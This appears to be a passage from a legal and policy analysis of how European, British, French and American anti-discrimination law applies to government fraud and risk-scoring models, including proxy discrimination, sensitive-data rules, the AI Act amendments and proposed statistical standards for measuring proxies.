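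The aim of a fraud score is rarely in dispute. An agency can show that the score is appropriate by comparing it with random selection, as DWP did for its advances model. The Dutch student grant agency DUO never evaluated its score, so it would have had little evidence that the score was appropriate. Necessity is harder to show, because the agency must explain why it could not have used something less harmful. The Court gives governments wide discretion in social policy, but it has also held that generalisations are not enough and that saving money alone cannot justify discrimination.

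The less harmful alternative must also be lawful. Rodolfa and colleagues reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy by giving each group its own threshold. A European agency that set thresholds by ethnic group would be deciding partly by ethnicity, which the law allows only under narrow exceptions for positive action. Changing the label or the target does not raise this problem.

A claimant usually shows the disadvantage with statistics, and the burden of proof then passes to the other side. Two rulings help claimants who cannot find out how a model works. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand, and the European Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants were less likely to pass a test they needed for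 promotion, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why. Someone disadvantaged by a risk score should therefore not have to identify the feature responsible, though they still need figures for their group.

The attributes that EU law protects depend on the setting. The Racial Equality Directive covers social security, healthcare and education, but the EU's rules on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation apply only to work. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of grounds that ends with "other status". *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) compares open and closed lists, using the example of Dutch car insurers that charged more if a customer's apartment number included a letter. An open list could cover this rule and DUO's penalty for vocational students,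 while a closed list would cover the insurers' rule only if it happened to disadvantage a protected group. However, agencies would find it harder to know in advance what the law prohibits under an open list.

### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

In Europe, a public body can almost never justify direct discrimination, even if the attribute helps with prediction. In *Test-Achats* (2011), for example, the European Court of Justice ruled out sex as a factor in insurance premiums, although it helps to predict claims. A public body's chance of justifying a proxy therefore depends largely on whether using it counts as direct or indirect discrimination.

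In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Hilde Weerts and three colleagues argue that some proxies fall on the direct side. Unlike American law, European law does not require intent for direct discrimination. They propose two conditions. The proxy must have an "inextricable link" to the protected attribute, and it must have had a significant influence on a decision that treated someone less favourably. The courts have judged the first condition case by case:

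| Criterion | Attribute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Sex | Direct (*Dekker*, 1990) |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry | Sexual orientation | Direct (*Maruko*, 2008) |
| State pension age, when it was 60 for women and 65 for men | Sex | Direct (*James v Eastleigh*, 1990) |
| Wearing any visible religious, political or philosophical sign | Religion or belief | Not direct (*WABE*, 2021) |
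| Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of this kind | Religion or belief | Liable to be direct (*WABE*, 2021) |
| Country of birth | Ethnic origin | Not direct (*Jyske Finans*, 2017) |

British courts require an exact correspondence between the criterion and the protected attribute. In *James*, a council let people over state pension age into a swimming pool free, so men aged 60 to 64 paid and women of the same age did not. Everyone the rule harmed was a man, though it did not harm all men. The European Court seems to accept a looser fit, since some people wear a large sign for political rather than religious reasons. Weerts and her colleagues suggest that most of the cases share a deterministic link, which a court can test by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute.

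The test would exclude most of the features that statistical audits find. Weerts and her colleagues consider "husband" and "wife" in the Adult census data almost certainly inextricable from sex. All 23 people from Laos in the same data are in the "Asian or Pacific Islander" category, but a court would probably not treat Laos as inextricable from race, partly because of *Jyske Finans* and partly because there are so few of them. Rotterdam's language variables would also fail, since some people born in the Netherlands have weak Dutch too. The city's variable for age at first childbirth is a stronger candidate. If the city filled it in only for mothers, a model that raised scores because of it would have harmed only women.

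Features can also reveal a protected trait in combination. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year. Knowing that someone attended the school and is over a certain age reveals that he is male, though attendance alone would not. A model could find many such combinations, and it is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

The second condition excludes attributes that are only part of the background to a decision. If a woman who works at a women-only gym is fired for stealing from its changing room, the reason is the theft, even though she had access to the room because of her sex.

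Even a loose proxy can lead to direct discrimination if an official chose it because of the protected attribute. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The European Court of Justice held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents, even though some were not Roma. A model that learns from data to penalise a district has no such reasons, so claimants would have to examine why people chose its features.

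Under the inextricable-link test, an agency in Britain has almost no defence if everyone harmed by its criterion is a woman. If 94% of them are women, as among private household workers in the Adult data, the agency may defend the criterion by showing that it is useful. This is an odd result for machine learning because the harm is nearly the same in both cases, which gives courts a reason to examine the justification for a very close proxy more strictly.

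### France and Britain

A French case could show how a court applies these rules to a benefits score. Since 2010, the national family benefits fund, CNAF, has scored recipient households to decide whose claims to check. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the system. A year later, the court had not ruled. Amnesty International, one of the fifteen, objects that the system gives higher scores to people who have low incomes, are unemployed, live in deprived neighbourhoods, or work while receiving a disability benefit.

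French law protects more attributes than EU law, including a person's place of residence and vulnerability due to their economic situation. The claimants may therefore not need to show that neighbourhood or income is a proxy for another protected attribute. CNAF's best defence is probably that means-tested benefits change whenever earnings do, so mistakes are more common among people with low and irregular incomes. That would make the score appropriate, but to show that it is also necessary, CNAF would have to explain why it could not prevent the mistakes in another way, such as by taking earnings directly from employers' records.

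In Britain, public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before anyone brings a claim. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, even though there was no proof that it was. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, told public bodies in 2022 that the duty also covers AI systems they buy. After *Bridges*, an agency can hardly cite a vendor's secrecy or its own lack of data as a reason for not testing a model.

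### Rules on sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an agency can test for sex or age bias much more easily.

Proxies can themselves be sensitive data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partner's name. It held that the name counts as sensitive data because it can reveal the official's sexual orientation. Applied broadly, this reasoning could cover surnames, languages and many other columns in a welfare file. An agency might then need a special legal basis for the features it uses to score people, as well as for the data it uses to check the scores.

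The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many that help public authorities grant or withdraw benefits. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* explains that the regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and broadened it.

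Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the exception now extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems. For high-risk systems, the processing must be strictly necessary and is allowed only if synthetic or anonymised data would not serve the purpose. The provider must also limit re-use of the data it processes, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

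The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which include examining training data for bias, from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association. Until then, an agency has clearer permission to look for bias, but the AI Act does not require it to. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so probably neither the permission nor the duty would apply to a score like DUO's.

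In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they do not use the data to make decisions about the individuals concerned. The main obstacle to such monitoring at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is therefore probably missing answers to questions about these characteristics, rather than a legal ban.

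### Intent and disparate impact in the United States

The US Constitution prohibits a government from discriminating intentionally, but a disproportionate effect alone does not violate it. The Supreme Court established this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) and added in *Feeney* (1979) that foreseeing the effect is not enough to prove intent. If a state puts race in a model, a court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use race no more than necessary. If the state leaves race out and the model relies on proxies that nobody chose for their racial effect, the Constitution offers almost no protection against that effect.

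For decades, regulations filled part of this gap. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those run by most state welfare agencies, hospitals and universities. Departments' regulations under Title VI also banned ways of running these programmes that had a discriminatory effect. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce that ban, so only the federal government could enforce it.

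In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December, the Justice Department removed this liability from its Title VI regulations (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025). Willett notes in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI* that the department skipped the customary public comment period. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) report in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* that the department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims.

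The Commerce Department followed in April 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that adopted the Justice Department's reasoning. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued its rule in June, and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) announced its own in July. On 24 July, the Department of Health and Human Services removed its disparate impact provisions with immediate effect and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

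The Justice Department's main legal argument is that the old regulations prohibited conduct that Title VI permits. *Sandoval* partly supports this. The Court assumed the regulations were valid but saw "considerable tension" between them and its earlier decisions. The department also argues that an organisation can avoid liability only by analysing its results by race and then adjusting them, and that this pushes it towards the racial balancing that the Constitution forbids.

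The second argument is weaker where an agency can reduce a disparity without using race to decide anyone's case. For example, changing the label from cost to illness in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made its predictions better suited to the programme's purpose. Without disparate-impact rules, a hospital has less reason to look for such a mistake. Education Week (2026) suggests that a similar "compliance effect" may disappear from schools, where districts had tried alternatives to conventional discipline. Education Secretary Linda McMahon welcomed the change, saying teachers would keep control of their classrooms without fear of "weaponized antidiscrimination laws".

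Some disparate-impact law remains. Congress wrote it into the statute on employment discrimination, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). According to Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, the housing department proposed in January 2026 to eliminate its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. States can also adopt their own disparate-impact rules, as New Jersey did in 2025.

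Many government scores fall outside these laws. Title VI does not apply to the federal government's own decisions, so the racial gap in tax audits would be unlawful only if officials had intended it. Elzayn and colleagues traced most of that gap to the choice of target, and they had no evidence that officials intended it.

### Corrections that use race

An agency can use race to test a model, to train it or to score people, and the legal risk rises in that order. Testing doesn't change anyone's score, but scoring people by race, or setting a different threshold for each race, is a racial classification. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) considers it likely, if not certain, that the ruling bars a race variable in an admissions algorithm.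 A benefits or health agency that used such a variable would also face strict scrutiny.

Methods that use race only in training are in between. Pope and Sydnor's correction needs everyone's race to estimate the weights, but the finished model gives the same score to two people who differ only in race. Swisher similarly argues that a limit on how closely a model's output may track race should survive a constitutional challenge, since the limit constrains the system's design and gives no individual a benefit or burden because of race. Swisher also cites *Inclusive Communities*, where the Court approved of removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

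Opponents argue that the designer still chose the weights with race in mind, and that some people lose a place as a result. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination against those who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that the exam would have exposed it to liability. But the Court also said that, before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to all races.

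*Ricci* concerned employment law, but it suggests that an agency should correct a model before using it rather than rearrange the results afterwards. Legal scholars disagree about how far this principle extends. Fagan cites Pauline Kim, who thinks that some ways of removing bias are not discrimination, and Sandra Mayson, who notes that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination. Now that disparate-impact liability under Title VI has ended, an agency can also no longer argue that it needed such corrections to comply with those rules.

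### Neutral criteria chosen to widen access

In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memorandum on discrimination by recipients of federal funds. It treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation selects it because it correlates with a protected attribute, or uses it to advantage or disadvantage people based on that attribute. Hogan Lovells' *Attorney General Bondi issues memorandum regarding unlawful discrimination* quotes the memorandum's advice that socioeconomic status, first-generation status and geographic diversity "must not be used" if the purpose is to prioritise people by race or sex. Higher Ed Dive reports that the advice also covers regional scholarships if a college chose the regions to change its racial mix.

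The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Releases Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) says that the recommendations are not binding, but ignoring them could still be expensive. The release warns that organisations can lose their federal grants for violations, and Cooley's *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025) notes that the department has started an initiative to pursue discrimination by grant recipients under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

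The best argument for the memorandum's position is that it applies one rule to everyone. Fagan imagines a college that wants fewer East Asian students and finds that they tend to combine high test scores with many hours of volunteering. If the college marked down applicants with that combination for this reason, it would clearly be discriminating, even though it never used race. Supporters can ask why a criterion chosen to raise another group's share should be different, given that places are limited. They can also quote the old principle, repeated in the Harvard decision, that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

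The opposing argument is that wanting to include more people is different from wanting to exclude the rest. A preference for low-income applicants helps poor people of every race, including races that are already well represented. The memorandum's rule could also discourage agencies from removing barriers. An employer that drops an unnecessary height requirement because it excludes women has chosen its new criteria partly for their effect on women, but few people would call the change discrimination against men.

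In the leading decision, *Coalition for TJ* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective high school in Fairfax County, Virginia. In 2020, the school board had abolished the entrance test, reserved places for the best pupils from every middle school and given weight to factors such as family income. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. The court noted that this was still larger than their share of applications, and it did not regard the board's wish for wider access as an intent to harm them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, so the ruling remains in force in five states, but the refusal does not mean that the justices agree with it.

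Courts have also limited how the government can impose its view. In August 2025, Judge Stephanie Gallagher struck down two Education Department actions that threatened to cut funding to schools and universities over diversity programmes (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). One had warned colleges against dropping standardised tests to increase racial diversity. She ruled against the department largely because it had skipped required procedures, so the ruling does not settle whether neutral criteria of this kind are lawful. It also did not concern the Justice Department's memorandum.

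Under the memorandum, a health department may send nurses to poor districts because poverty predicts illness, but a department using an identical model would break the law if it chose those districts for their racial composition. Agencies therefore have good reason to record why each feature serves the programme. They may also become reluctant to keep records of tests for racial disparity, in case an opponent uses them as evidence of motive.

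### Proposals for a legal standard

American law has no agreed measure of how strong a proxy may be. Fagan proposes that if two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the agency should use the one with less "proxy power", meaning that a trait such as race indirectly explains less of the outcome. For example, if an employer's model selects 60 men and 40 women when it includes applicants' university subjects, but selects 50 of each and predicts the same profit without them, the employer would have to drop the subjects. The method only works if the agency states a measurable goal, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two models achieve it equally well.

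Fagan would add two simpler rules. The first would prohibit near-perfect substitutes for a protected attribute when other features could serve the same purpose. The second would set a cap on proxy power. Below the cap, courts would ignore differences between models and agencies could stop searching for a better one. Fagan illustrates this with a cap of 5 percentage points of R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. A court would add race to each model and see how much R-squared rises. If it rose by 4 points for one model and 6 for another, the first would be preferable. If it rose by less than 5 for both, the agency could use either.

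A serious flaw in this measure is that a model containing a perfect proxy for race passes, because adding race explains no more of the variation. In Fagan's own example, a bank predicts default from changes of surname and joint accounts. These two features predict default only because they reveal divorce, and they explain all of the variation. Adding marital status cannot raise R-squared above 100%, so the measured proxy power is zero.

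This measure can even rank models in the wrong order. In the earlier benefit claims example, adding S to the model that uses moving house raises R-squared by 1.1 points. Adding S to a model with no features, which cannot contain a proxy, raises it by 2.9. Fagan warns that the measure needs careful analysis and mentions others, including Pope and Sydnor's method. A court would do better to compare each feature's weight with and without S. In this example, that comparison shows that more than half the weight on moving house is a proxy effect.

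Swisher proposes a limit on the mutual information between a model's output and a protected attribute. Suppose a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information is 0.278 bits, on a scale from 0, where the recommendations reveal nothing about race, to 1, where they reveal it completely. If the limit were 0.1 bits, the law would presume that the model discriminates. The organisation would then have to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists. Claimants would not have to identify the feature responsible, as is already the case in Britain under *Essop*.

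Few public programmes would exceed the threshold in either proposal. Amsterdam's first welfare model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, but if the two groups were the same size, the mutual information between being flagged and being non-Dutch would be about 0.025 bits. The US tax authority audits about 0.5% of returns. A decision that rare carries less than 0.05 bits of information about anything, so the audits would pass even if every person audited were Black. Fagan's cap has a similar problem with outcomes that are hard to predict. The New York bail model that included race explained 4.5% of the variation in missed court dates, so adding race could not raise R-squared by 5 points. A workable limit would have to depend on how many people a programme selects and how predictable the outcome is.

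A standard also needs someone with the data to apply it. Fagan would leave the burden of finding a better model on the person who complains, provided they can get the data to test alternatives. Swisher would require agencies and companies to assess a system's effects on protected groups before using it, and to let the public comment. A current lawsuit shows why it is difficult to rely on claimants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. In May 2026, the court refused to give him the company's bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for legal advice. Law firms now advise other companies to organise their tests the same way.
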